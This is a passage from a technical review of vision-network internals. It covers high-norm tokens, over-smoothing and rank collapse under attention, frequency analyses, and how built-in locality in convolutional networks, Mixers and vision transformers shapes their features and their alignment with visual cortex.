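Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tracked the lengths of the patch vectors through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP's image network. The long vectors appeared after the channel-mixing MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons seemed to drive them. The class token began to attend heavily to those patches only afterwards. Jiang and colleagues could place the long vectors on any patch, or on an extra token outside the image, by moving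 the activity of these neurons. Switching the neurons off lowered the accuracy by about 20 per cent. The network depends on the vectors, and attention uses them once they exist, much as the term $\bar q \cdot \tilde k_j$ allows.

### Which architectures have them

High-norm tokens don't require a large model. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in small models such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, but not in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, or in the base version of DINOv2. They also found them in Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, so the tokens don't require attention across the whole image. In PVT, a transformer that coarsens its grid in stages, the tokens carried precise information about position, the reverse of what Darcet and colleagues had seen. *DINOv3* (2025) describes the same high-norm tokens in a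 model with 7 billion parameters and uses four registers to remove them.

Evidence from models without attention is mixed. *Mamba-R* (2024) reports similar artefacts in Vision Mamba, a state-space model for images, and adds registers to deal with them. Yu and Park found that the longest vectors in VMamba, a related model, are in the background, although their lengths vary smoothly, with no separate group of outliers. The pattern remained when they removed the state-space component and retrained the model. By contrast, *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* lists three ResNets, which are convolutional networks, as free of high-norm tokens, though each was trained differently. In MambaOut, another convolutional network, the long vectors lie on the object and carry information about its class, so they probably point in different directions for different classes.

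| Network | How it mixes positions | Long vectors | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large sizes | global attention | yes, on background | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINO | global attention | no | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| Swin | attention in local windows | yes, in coherent patches | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| VMamba | state-space scan | yes, on background, in a smooth range | Yu and Park |
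| MambaOut | depthwise convolution | yes, on objects | Yu and Park |
| ResNet | convolution | no | *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* |

None of these studies includes an MLP-Mixer, which would separate the two explanations. A Mixer has no queries or keys, so attention-sharpening cannot give its features a shared direction. But it has the same channel-mixing MLPs, skip connections and layer normalisation as a vision transformer, and Jiang and colleagues traced the long vectors to an MLP of this kind. Finding long background vectors in a large Mixer would show that self-attention is not needed to produce them. Finding none would suggest that a network forms them only when attention layers can use them.

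## The view that global mixing makes image positions alike faster than local mixing does

Drift makes the features of different images alike. The vectors at different positions in one image can also become alike, and neither effect implies the other. Suppose a network gives all 196 positions of a dog photograph the same vector, and all 196 positions of a ship photograph another vector at right angles to it. The two images are still easy to tell apart. Averaging over positions loses nothing here, so pooled features would look normal, but if each position were plotted as a separate point, the 196 points from each image would coincide.

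Over-smoothing is the growing similarity of positions with depth. The term comes from graph neural networks, which pass information between linked nodes. In its extreme form, rank collapse, the vectors at all positions of one input become multiples of a single vector. Researchers usually suspect self-attention of causing over-smoothing, because each attention layer averages over the whole image and so should erase the differences between positions faster than a convolution, which covers only a small window.

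### Why attention on its own loses rank

The best support for this view is a theorem. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed networks that consist only of self-attention layers, without skip connections or channel-mixing MLPs. They split the feature table into a part that is the same at every position and a remainder, $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If $R$ is zero, all positions are identical. For one layer with $H$ heads they derived

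$$\lVert R' \rVert \le c\,\lVert R \rVert^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{D_h}},$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the learned weights and the norm combines the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute values. With $c = 1$ and a remainder of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, to 0.002 after two and to less than a hundred-millionth after three. Dong and colleagues call this convergence doubly exponential, because the exponent itself grows as $3^L$ with the number of layers $L$.

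The cube arises because similar positions compute similar attention weights. When the scores are split into shared and varying parts, as in the analysis of drift, only the product of the two varying parts, $\tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j$, makes one row of the attention table differ from another. Both parts come from $R$, so the product contains $R$ twice. If the product were zero, all positions would take the same weighted average and become identical in a single layer. When it is small, the rows differ slightly, and applying them to $R$ brings in the third factor.

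At realistic sizes the bound guarantees little, because it shrinks with depth only if the initial remainder is below $1/\sqrt{c}$. A table of 196 positions and 768 channels whose entries typically differ by 1 from their column's mean has a remainder of about 300 in this norm, so $c$ would have to be below about 0.00001 for the bound to shrink. Dong and colleagues describe their condition as pessimistic, since the networks they tested collapsed much more readily.

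Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, also found gaps in the proof. One step holds only if the varying part of the scores differs by at most 1 within a row, an assumption that Dong and colleagues confirmed they had left out. Another step uses an inequality that fails for a 2 by 2 example. An extra factor that depends on the number of positions seems to repair it. For 196 positions, this factor multiplies $c$ by 14 but does not change the cube.

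Dong and colleagues ran three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. They measured the remainder relative to the size of the features after each layer, before and after training. Without skip connections, all three models collapsed rapidly. Keeping the MLPs did not help, although in theory they slow the collapse by stretching differences. Dong and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because removing the skip connections gives the MLPs in a trained network very unfamiliar inputs.

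The guarantee does not hold with skip connections. One route through the network bypasses every attention layer and carries the input unchanged, and Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the remainder from shrinking at any depth. They also trained a single attention layer to move two points along two arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without a skip connection or an MLP, the two points converged in a model of width 32, but the effect was hardly visible at width 128. None of these experiments used images or compared global with local mixing.

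### Averaging on a ring of 14 positions

A small example makes that comparison. Put 14 positions in a ring, so that there is no border, with one number at each. Under uniform global attention, every position receives the mean of all 14 numbers, and one layer erases all differences. Under three-wide averaging, each position receives the mean of its own number and its two neighbours'. A wave that completes $k$ cycles around the ring keeps its shape and is multiplied by

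$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi k/14)}{3}$$

in each layer. For the slowest wave, with one cycle, the factor is 0.934, so about 44 per cent of it remains after 12 layers, the depth of ViT-Base. The wave with two cycles falls to 3 per cent. A pattern that alternates from one position to the next falls to two millionths. Local averaging therefore smooths as well, but it removes fine detail first and keeps broad differences, such as that between the two halves of an image, for much longer. The slowest wave needs 68 layers to fall below 1 per cent.

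Real attention is rarely uniform. If each position keeps 90 per cent of its own value and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over the ring, every wave shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per layer, and 28 per cent remains after 12 layers. The slowest wave shrinks faster than it does under local averaging, and all the others shrink more slowly. Sharp attention can also make positions alike, because they all receive the same vector if they put all their weight on the same target. How fast positions become alike depends on how much the rows of the attention table differ. A shared component in the queries, which drift can produce, makes the rows more similar.

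Restricting attention to small windows delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), a review, cites a proof that under pure attention, token vectors converge exponentially to a single vector whenever all tokens can reach some shared token, directly or through several layers. Overlapping windows meet this condition, but separate windows that never exchange information don't.

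The ring example also omits learned weights, which can be negative in a convolution. The kernel $(-1, 3, -1)$, for instance, sharpens the features. It keeps the mean, multiplies the slowest wave by 1.2 and multiplies the alternating pattern by 5. After 12 such layers, the slowest wave would be almost nine times as strong as at the start. Global mixing therefore smooths faster than local mixing only when the layers average.

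### Why the theorem does not cover the Mixer

The softmax forces attention to average, because it makes every weight positive and each row of weights add up to 1. Wang and colleagues use the Perron–Frobenius theorem on positive matrices to prove that applying such a matrix repeatedly preserves the constant pattern exactly and makes all other patterns fade. They extend the result to other kinds of attention whose weights come from a softmax.

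The token-mixing weights of an MLP-Mixer may be negative and need not add up to 1. With two positions, a layer could add $-0.5$ times each position's value to the other. Values of 3 and 1 would become 2.5 and $-0.5$, so their mean would fall from 2 to 1 while their difference would grow from 2 to 3. The Mixer also has a nonlinearity between its two token-mixing matrices, which the proof does not cover. A long product of matrices tends to lose rank whatever the signs of their entries, but the remaining pattern need not be uniform across positions.

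The theorem therefore divides the families by the sign of their weights, not by how far they mix. Neither the Mixer, which mixes globally, nor convolution, which mixes locally, has to average. A network that replaces attention with average pooling over small windows does have to, even though it mixes locally. Dong, Wang and their colleagues ran their experiments only on transformers, so how similar the positions become in a trained Mixer is an open question.

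### What weight decay favours in a single block

In *Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2022) compared attention and the Mixer by working out which solutions training favors. They considered one block trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and rewrote its training problem as a convex one, in which every local minimum is also global.

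Without the softmax, an attention head computes $X W_1 X^\top X W_2$. The output then depends on the weights only through products of an entry of $W_1$ and an entry of $W_2$, which can be summed over all heads into one large matrix $Z$. For a given $Z$, the smallest possible weight penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm of $Z$, the sum of its singular values. Penalising this norm favours a $Z$ of low rank, and because the rank of $Z$ is the number of heads needed to build it, the penalty favours few distinct heads. This bias concerns the weights and does not imply that the features have low rank or that the positions are alike.

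Sahiner and colleagues' clustering theorem groups channels, although their abstract describes attention as clustering the tokens by similarity. In the convex problem, the matrix $G = X^\top X$ multiplies the blocks of $Z$. Each entry of $G$ measures how strongly two channels vary together across the positions of an image. If the channels form groups that are uncorrelated in every image, the problem splits into one part per group. With a ReLU in place of the softmax, each token's contribution to these correlations can also switch on or off separately.

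Sahiner and colleagues derived the same nuclear-norm penalty for the Mixer as for attention. In the Mixer, the entries of $X$ multiply the blocks of $Z$, whereas in attention the correlations between channels do. The Mixer's blocks can also produce any pattern over the positions. An ordinary two-layer network without token mixing has a nuclear-norm penalty too. The preference for low rank therefore comes from applying weight decay to matrices that multiply each other, and it does not distinguish attention from the Mixer. The analysis also omits the softmax, which they found intractable, so it leaves out the averaging that drives rank collapse.

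In their experiment, they froze a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained a single new block on its features to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They measured only accuracy, which with ReLUs was 80.2 per cent for the Mixer block, 74.7 for attention and 73.1 for a plain MLP. The frozen network, gMLP, was itself MLP-based, which may have favoured the Mixer.

### Smoothing and sharpening as frequencies

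Many studies describe the contrast between attention and convolution in terms of low-pass filters, which keep slow variation and remove fast variation, but they don't all define frequency the same way. Wang and colleagues treat the mean over positions as low frequency and everything else as high. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, use the ordinary spatial sense, in which high frequencies are fine detail. The wave with one cycle around the ring is therefore high frequency by Wang and colleagues' definition and low frequency by Park and Kim's.

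Wang and colleagues also bounded how much of the variation between positions survives one attention layer. With $n$ positions and scores no larger than $\alpha$ in absolute value, the surviving fraction is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha} + n - 1}} \;\lVert W_V \rVert_2,$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values. The square root is never below 1, so the bound predicts shrinkage only if $W_V$ itself shrinks vectors. For 196 positions and scores up to 1, the square root is 2.7. Uniform attention erases all variation, but even there the root is 1. The formula therefore cannot show how fast a trained network smooths.

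Their measurements are more useful. In DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 12 layers, the variation between positions fell exponentially with depth once they removed the skip connections. With the skip connections in place, the variation's share of the features still fell in the later layers, and it fell faster in a 24-layer version. They then added a learned factor to each attention head that could strengthen the non-uniform part of its weights. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.8 to 80.7 per cent with 12 layers, while doubling the depth instead raised it to 80.5. A second method, which rescales the mean and the variation separately in each channel, reached 80.9. In both methods the learned factors amplified the variation, and more strongly in deeper layers. For Swin, which attends within local windows, the gains were only 0.4 and 0.5 points. That fits the idea that global attention smooths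 more, but Swin started from a higher accuracy and differs from DeiT in other ways too.

Park and Kim measured the spatial frequencies of features layer by layer. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the MLPs raised high frequencies and the attention layers nearly always reduced them, except early in the network, where attention raised them too. Attention also reduced the variance between positions, while the MLPs in the transformer and the convolutions in a ResNet increased it. They summarise this by calling attention a low-pass filter and convolution a high-pass filter.

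The same measurements complicate the idea of collapse, because the variance between positions tended to grow with depth. Attention lowered it, but other layers raised it by more. However, variance depends on the length of the vectors, so it can grow while the angles between them shrink.

Park and Kim also varied the reach of attention while keeping its other properties. On CIFAR-100, attention within 5 by 5 windows gave lower training and test errors than attention over the full 8 by 8 grid, which they attribute to easier optimisation. This is the right design for testing whether reach matters, but they compared errors and the shape of the training loss, not the similarity of positions.

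*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-B did as well as the transformers ConViT, Swin and Twins on images filtered to keep only low frequencies, but worse on images filtered to keep only high ones. ConViT has a convolution-like operation, and Swin and Twins use feature maps at several scales. The test measures which frequencies a network can use, so it gives only indirect evidence about the network's features.

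The evidence for convolution is almost entirely observational. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) notes that earlier work had examined the spectral properties of convolutions mainly by adding noise at chosen frequencies or inspecting pre-trained models. Trained convolutional networks tend to sharpen features, but no theorem can show that convolution is a high-pass filter in general, because a three-wide average, which blurs, is also a convolution.

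### Over-smoothing in trained vision transformers

Attention with a skip connection does not have to smooth features either, as Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) showed in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*. Wang and colleagues had argued that skip connections only delay the loss of variation, because they amplify the mean and the variation alike. Dovonon and colleagues analysed a layer that computes $X + AXW$, with the same attention table $A$ and weight matrix $W$ at every depth. If $a$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ and $w$ an eigenvalue of $W$, each layer multiplies the matching part of the features by $1 + aw$. The constant pattern over positions has $a = 1$.

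The outcome then depends on the sign of $w$. If $w = 0.5$, the constant pattern grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer and a pattern with $a = 0.2$ grows by 1.1, so after 12 layers the second pattern's strength relative to the first is down to 2 per cent of its initial value. If $w = -0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the differences between positions grow relative to the mean by a factor of 1.8 per layer. The layer sharpens the features by subtracting a blurred copy of them, which may explain why attention raised high frequencies in Park and Kim's early layers. Without the skip connection, the features collapse whatever the sign of $w$.

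Even the sharpening case usually ends in rank collapse at infinite depth, because a single combination comes to dominate and all positions become multiples of one vector. These multiples can still differ in length or sign, so the positions need not be alike. Dovonon and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims: that the vectors become identical, that the angles between them vanish, and that the matrix they form approaches rank one. Each claim implies the next, but not the one before it.

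They then measured all three in trained networks. In four models pre-trained on ImageNet (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L), the positions moved towards over-smoothing with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, all three measures moved away from over-smoothing. They also recorded how the features changed across each type of layer:

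| Model | Change in cosine between positions, attention | Same, MLPs | Change in effective rank, attention | Same, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.2 | +5.2 |
| ViT-S | +0.13 | +0.26 | −15.5 | −13.4 |
| ViT-B | +0.16 | +0.01 | −10.2 | −10.3 |
| ViT-L | +0.07 | −0.06 | −18.7 | −17.3 |
| DeiT-B | +0.19 | −0.05 | −14.3 | −8.8 |
| DeiT3-L | +0.21 | +0.12 | −16.9 | −21.1 |

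Attention raised the cosine similarity between positions in all six models, while the MLPs had no consistent effect on it. In the ImageNet models, however, effective rank fell about as much across the MLPs, which mix no positions, as across attention, and layer normalisation restored much of the lost rank. These figures support the idea that attention aligns positions, but not that attention alone causes the loss of rank.

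When Dovonon and colleagues forced the eigenvalues of $W$ to be negative during training, smoothing fell by every measure on CIFAR-100, but the constraint had little effect on cosine similarity on ImageNet. Their theory leaves out MLPs and layer normalisation, and they suggest that negative normalisation weights can reverse a layer's behaviour.

Other work finds that collapse in trained networks is partial. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and a vision transformer have groups of tokens with a mutual cosine of 1, while other tokens remain distinct, so the rank falls but not to one. Such groups raise the average cosine without making the whole image uniform. *Token Contrast for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports that a vision transformer's patch vectors are diverse in the early layers and highly similar in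 the late ones. Its method uses the intermediate layers to guide the final one, because locating objects requires patches that differ.

The training objective may also matter. *A Study on Transformer Configuration and Training Objective* (2022) finds over-smoothing in CLIP similar to that in an ordinary vision transformer, but hardly any in OPT, a language model trained to predict the next token. CLIP's objective uses one vector for the whole image, while next-token prediction requires a useful vector at every position. The two models also differ in data and modality, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the objective is responsible, a network with global attention will keep its positions distinct when training rewards that.

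Some smoothing may also be useful. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) cites work on graph networks that separates a helpful effect, removing noise within a group of similar nodes, from a harmful one, blending different groups. It argues that collapse is neither always good nor always bad, and its modified attention heads smooth tokens on purpose. In an image classifier, patches of the same object could become alike without making the classification less accurate.

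The similarity of positions also changes during training. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) reports that during long training without labels, recognition of whole images can keep improving while the patch features get worse at tasks such as outlining objects. DINOv3 counters this with Gram anchoring, which uses an earlier checkpoint as a teacher for later training. In the 2026 paper, changing how the class token and the patches interact worked better than constraining the final patch features directly. Depth and reach stay the same throughout such a run, so neither can explain the decline by itself.

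## The view that built-in locality gives features their structure

Besides slowing the smoothing of features, the locality of convolution may give them their structure before training starts, and training then refines that structure. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface or edge, so a layer that combines only neighbours responds to parts of the scene even when its weights are random.

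"Structure" can mean that the features are useful for training a classifier from few examples or for predicting how a brain responds to a picture. It can also mean the shape of the cloud of feature vectors, such as the number of directions that carry the variance. Nearly all the evidence concerns usefulness, so the claim that locality raises or lowers the dimension of the features needs separate evidence.

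### Untrained networks that predict visual cortex

The best evidence for this view comes from neuroscience. Networks trained to recognise images predict activity in the visual cortex well, but it was unclear whether this was due to their training or their architecture. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, isolated the effect of architecture by using random weights.

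ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes an experiment on dozens of random networks of three kinds: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole input. The researchers widened the last layer in each kind by orders of magnitude to get many more random features, then fitted a linear map from the features to recorded brain responses. Some responses came from single neurons of macaques, in the intermediate visual area V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. The others came from human functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow.

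Extra width helped transformers and fully connected networks a little, and convolutional networks far more. The best convolutional networks combined spatial pooling, which coarsens the grid, with growing channel counts and a nonlinear function. On monkey IT, some of these untrained networks rivalled AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, trained on ImageNet. On the human scans, the best untrained networks approached the trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70 per cent of its performance in higher ventral regions, which respond to objects and scenes. Transformers and fully connected networks stayed well behind, even with the same number of features.

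The researchers tested what made the difference with two ablations, experiments that each disable one ingredient. Without the ReLUs, prediction dropped sharply and extra width no longer helped. When the researchers shuffled the image pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a contiguous patch, prediction also fell and extra width helped less. The number of parameters stayed about the same in both cases.

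A simplified case helps to explain both results. Take one random convolutional layer with $M$ filters $w_m$, followed by an average over all $N$ positions. If $p_i(x)$ is the patch of image $x$ around position $i$, the features are

$$\phi_m(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\left(w_m \cdot p_i(x)\right).$$

As $M$ grows, the inner product of two images' feature vectors, divided by $M$, approaches

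$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \kappa\left(p_i(x), p_j(x')\right), \qquad \kappa(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\sigma(w \cdot a)\,\sigma(w \cdot b)\right].$$

This layer compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other, so moving an object across the image hardly changes the result. A random fully connected layer computes $\sigma(w_m \cdot x)$ from the whole image. As the layer gets wider, the inner products of its features approach $\kappa(x, x')$, which compares the two images pixel by pixel and changes a great deal when the object moves. In both cases, the architecture fixes the comparison, and extra width only brings the features closer to it.

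Without the nonlinearity, $\kappa(a,b)$ is $a \cdot b$, and the double sum reduces to the inner product of the two images' average patches. Ignoring the border, an average patch is the image's average colour repeated at every pixel, so even a million linear filters would produce features with only three dimensions. The networks in the experiment pool in stages and lose less, but a purely linear network's features can't have more dimensions than its input, however wide the network is.

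Kazemian and colleagues varied the number of features in the last layer, which sets the size of the space but not how evenly the cloud fills it. They also ran a principal component analysis on the wide convolutional features and found that a smaller number of components predicted the brain responses nearly as well. The useful part of the cloud therefore has fewer dimensions than the layer has features, but this does not show whether convolution spreads features more or less evenly than attention. The prediction score does not show this either, because a linear map can stretch or shrink any direction. An even cloud and a squashed copy of it therefore predict the brain equally well, apart from the effect of any penalty on large weights.

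Brain-like features are also not necessarily good for recognition. ScienceBlog reports that a linear classifier using features from the best untrained convolutional network was far worse at classifying scenes from the Places365 dataset than one using features from the trained AlexNet.

### How far the brain evidence reaches

Results from other studies of untrained networks are more consistent for early visual cortex than for later areas. Farahat (2025), in a doctoral thesis, found that sufficiently complex random convolutional networks predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. But *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random convolutional networks that match the brain better than trained classifiers do. An evolutionary search selected these networks' architectures for their brain scores. This puts information about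 the brain into the architectures, so the results are weak evidence about what convolution alone contributes.

Networks with similar prediction scores can also differ greatly on other measures. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), VGG-16, a convolutional network, scored 0.285 for predicting held-out brain data when trained and 0.258 with random weights. The gap was much wider, 0.720 against 0.498, on a second score that compares how well a network recovers the successive dimensions of the brain responses. The profiles of random vision transformers differed most in shape from the brain's own, which fits Kazemian and colleagues' ranking.

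Untrained convolutional networks sometimes match activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than trained ones do. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) attributes this to the built-in biases of convolution, including local connections. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that training lowers the V1 alignment score under all four learning rules tested, a result that held after a later correction to how two of the rules were evaluated. These scores come from representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares two tables of similarities between pairs of images.

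*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) concludes that the ranking depends on a normalisation convention. A measure based on how closely each image's response pattern follows the average pattern over all images predicted the V1 score, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across untrained and trained versions of one small network and 0.79 across ImageNet models. The average pattern is the shared component that produces drift. Part of the untrained networks' advantage in V1 may therefore come from a common direction in their features and have little to do with locality. Kazemian and colleagues' linear fits should be less affected, because a fit with an intercept ignores any vector that all images share.

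Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, used an 11-layer convolutional network with fixed spatial filters. They set its channel-mixing weights layer by layer to the principal components of its responses to unlabelled photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the network predicted activity in high-level visual cortex much better than the same architecture with random weights.

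They also tested whether people could recognise what a last-layer channel responds to. Participants saw a group of images that drove the channel strongly in one direction and chose which of two other groups matched it, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 68 per cent for the untrained network, 60 per cent when only the last layer learned, 87 per cent after unsupervised learning on 10,000 images and 96 per cent after full supervised training. The architecture alone gives features that people can partly recognise, but most of the improvement came from fitting every layer to the statistics of images.

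Training may also reduce the differences between architectures. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found that nine architectures all predicted human responses to 62 object images well after training and fitting. Any advantage convolution has at random weights may therefore not last.

### Local and global heads in vision transformers

A network that can mix globally may still learn to mix locally where that helps. To test this, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured the average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches each head attends to, weighted by attention and averaged over 5,000 images. In vision transformers trained on JFT-300M, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, while all heads in the highest layers were global.

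When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse than with a larger dataset. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned local heads even on ImageNet and performed about as well with either dataset. The amount of data needed for locality to appear therefore depends on the model's size. Locality and accuracy rose together in the large models, but more data could have caused both.

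They then tested whether access to distant patches produces different features. They took subsets of heads from the first block of a trained transformer, ranging from the most local to the most global, and computed the CKA between each subset's output and the early layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as mean attention distance grew, which is good evidence that global heads compute something that early convolutional layers do not.

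Choosing heads from a trained network doesn't change what any head has learned, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of distance. A head that attends mostly to its own patch passes on little besides that patch's content. An early ResNet layer is also close to the input, so the head's features may resemble the layer's because neither has changed the image much. A CKA score doesn't show whether local heads produce features of higher or lower dimension.

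In the same study, lower transformer layers had larger effective receptive fields than lower ResNet layers, and the transformer's receptive fields became global about halfway through the network. Even then, each position depended strongly on its own patch. Raghu and colleagues attribute this dependence to the skip connections. Removing those connections from one block also made the layers before it dissimilar to the layers after it.

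### Locality that comes from training

Locality can also come from the training recipe, even when the amount of data is fixed. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a small, 2.4-million-parameter vision transformer from scratch with and without three common techniques. AutoAugment distorts the training images by learned rules. Label smoothing softens the target labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.

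They measured attention distance on an 8 by 8 grid and divided it by the grid's diagonal, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The smallest distance of any head on CIFAR-100 varied with the recipe:

| Training recipe | Test accuracy (%) | Smallest attention distance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 48.5 | 0.316 |
| Label smoothing only | 49.2 | 0.315 |
| AutoAugment only | 55.2 | 0.254 |
| CutMix only | 55.1 | 0.021 |
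| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6 | 0.210 |
| All three | 63.4 | 0.008 |

Every recipe with CutMix had a head below 0.025, but without CutMix no head was below 0.21. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to classify from part of an image, which rewards features of small regions. Used alone, CutMix and AutoAugment raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, but only CutMix produced strongly local heads, so better accuracy does not require such heads.

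The most extreme of these heads barely mix positions, which makes them more like a 1 by 1 convolution than a 3 by 3 one. On this grid, attention spread evenly over all patches has a distance of about 0.42, compared with about 0.11 over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. A distance of 0.008 is about 0.08 grid steps. Every other patch is at least one step away, so a head with that distance gives at most 8 per cent of its weight to other patches. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the smallest distances with the full recipe were 0.199 and 0.244, well above those of a 3 by 3 window. The study used a single random seed and measured attention weights, not the geometry of the features.

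Researchers can also supply locality at the start of training. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) sets the initial attention weights so that each head imitates a small convolution filter. After training, the attention maps still had a convolutional pattern, though it was fainter in deeper layers. The method draws on a finding that ConvMixer, a convolutional network, did about as well with fixed random spatial filters as with trained ones.

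The Mixer's token-mixing layers are fully global and use no attention, but they can still learn local filters. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted the 196 weights of each hidden unit in the first three token-mixing MLPs of a Mixer trained on JFT-300M. Some units covered the whole image, while others responded to smaller regions. Many came in pairs with opposite signs, as filters in convolutional networks often do. The deeper layers had no clear structure.

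### Networks that know nothing about neighbours

Shuffling pixels shows how much an architecture relies on locality. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a Mixer and a ResNet on shuffled images, applying the same shuffle to every image. When they shuffled the order of the patches and the pixels within each patch, the Mixer learned exactly as well as it did on unshuffled images, while the ResNet's accuracy dropped significantly. The Mixer's first matrix has a separate weight for each pixel of a patch, and its token-mixing matrices have separate weights for each position, so reordering its weights compensates for a fixed shuffle. Shuffling pixels across the whole image reduced accuracy by about 45 per cent for the Mixer and about 75 per cent for the ResNet.

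The Mixer's freedom is a disadvantage when data are scarce. Trained on ImageNet alone, Mixer-B/16 reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, against 79.7 for the matching vision transformer, although their training losses were very similar. On 3 per cent of JFT-300M, all the Mixers overfitted strongly. The ResNets overfitted less, which Tolstikhin and colleagues tentatively attribute to the built-in biases of convolution. With more data, the large Mixer kept improving after the ResNet had levelled off. These results support the claim that locality helps a network learn from little data.

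Even a vision transformer has some built-in locality, because it groups neighbouring pixels into patches. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, removed this by treating every pixel as its own token, with learned position embeddings. On CIFAR-100, a small transformer reached 86.4 per cent accuracy with single pixels, against 83.7 with 2×2 patches. On low-resolution ImageNet, the single-pixel models scored 1.2, 0.4 and 1.3 points higher at three model sizes.

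These margins don't show that locality is harmful, because the single-pixel models also used far more computation. Single pixels give four times as many tokens as 2 by 2 patches, and therefore sixteen times as many attention weights. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed by shrinking the image along with the patch, the single-pixel model did worst because the shrunken image contained too little information. The comparison does show that a transformer with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours can learn from images.

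In another test, Nguyen and colleagues swapped pairs of pixels before cutting images into 16 by 16 patches, using the same swaps for every image. ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.8 to 80.5 per cent with 10,000 swaps, and to 57.6 per cent with 25,000, which move nearly every pixel. Removing the position embeddings lowered accuracy by only about 1.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that swapping pixels does so much damage because it also undermines weight sharing. The same weights are no longer applied to the same kind of content at every position, whereas a transformer on single pixels still treats all pixels alike. Weight sharing may therefore matter more than locality.

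In *Interpolated-MLPs*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried to vary the amount of built-in structure continuously. They trained a plain fully connected network alongside a convolutional network or a Mixer, whose layers they rewrote as large fully connected matrices $W_P$. After each full pass through the training data, they replaced the plain network's weights $W$ with $(1-\alpha)W + \alpha W_P$. At $\alpha = 0$ the network has no built-in structure, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the convolutional network or the Mixer.

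Accuracy fell and then rose as $\alpha$ increased, whereas it should have risen steadily if structure simply helped. With the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 58.4 per cent at $\alpha = 0$, 51.5 at 0.01 and 62.1 at 1, and the Mixer version had a similar dip. Wu and colleagues suspect that the two networks settle on different solutions, which interfere when averaged. If so, the dip reflects this interference more than the effect of a little locality. The scale is also hard to interpret because the replacement repeats every epoch. At $\alpha = 0.01$, 100 epochs would leave only 37 per cent of the plain network's starting weights, even ignoring what it learns in between. The results at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ do support the learning claim, since both structured networks beat the plain one on these small datasets.

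### Whether locality raises or lowers dimension

Hardly any of these experiments measured the dimension of the features:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Dimension of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemian and colleagues | architecture, width, ReLUs, pixel order | brain prediction | components needed for prediction, in convolutional networks |
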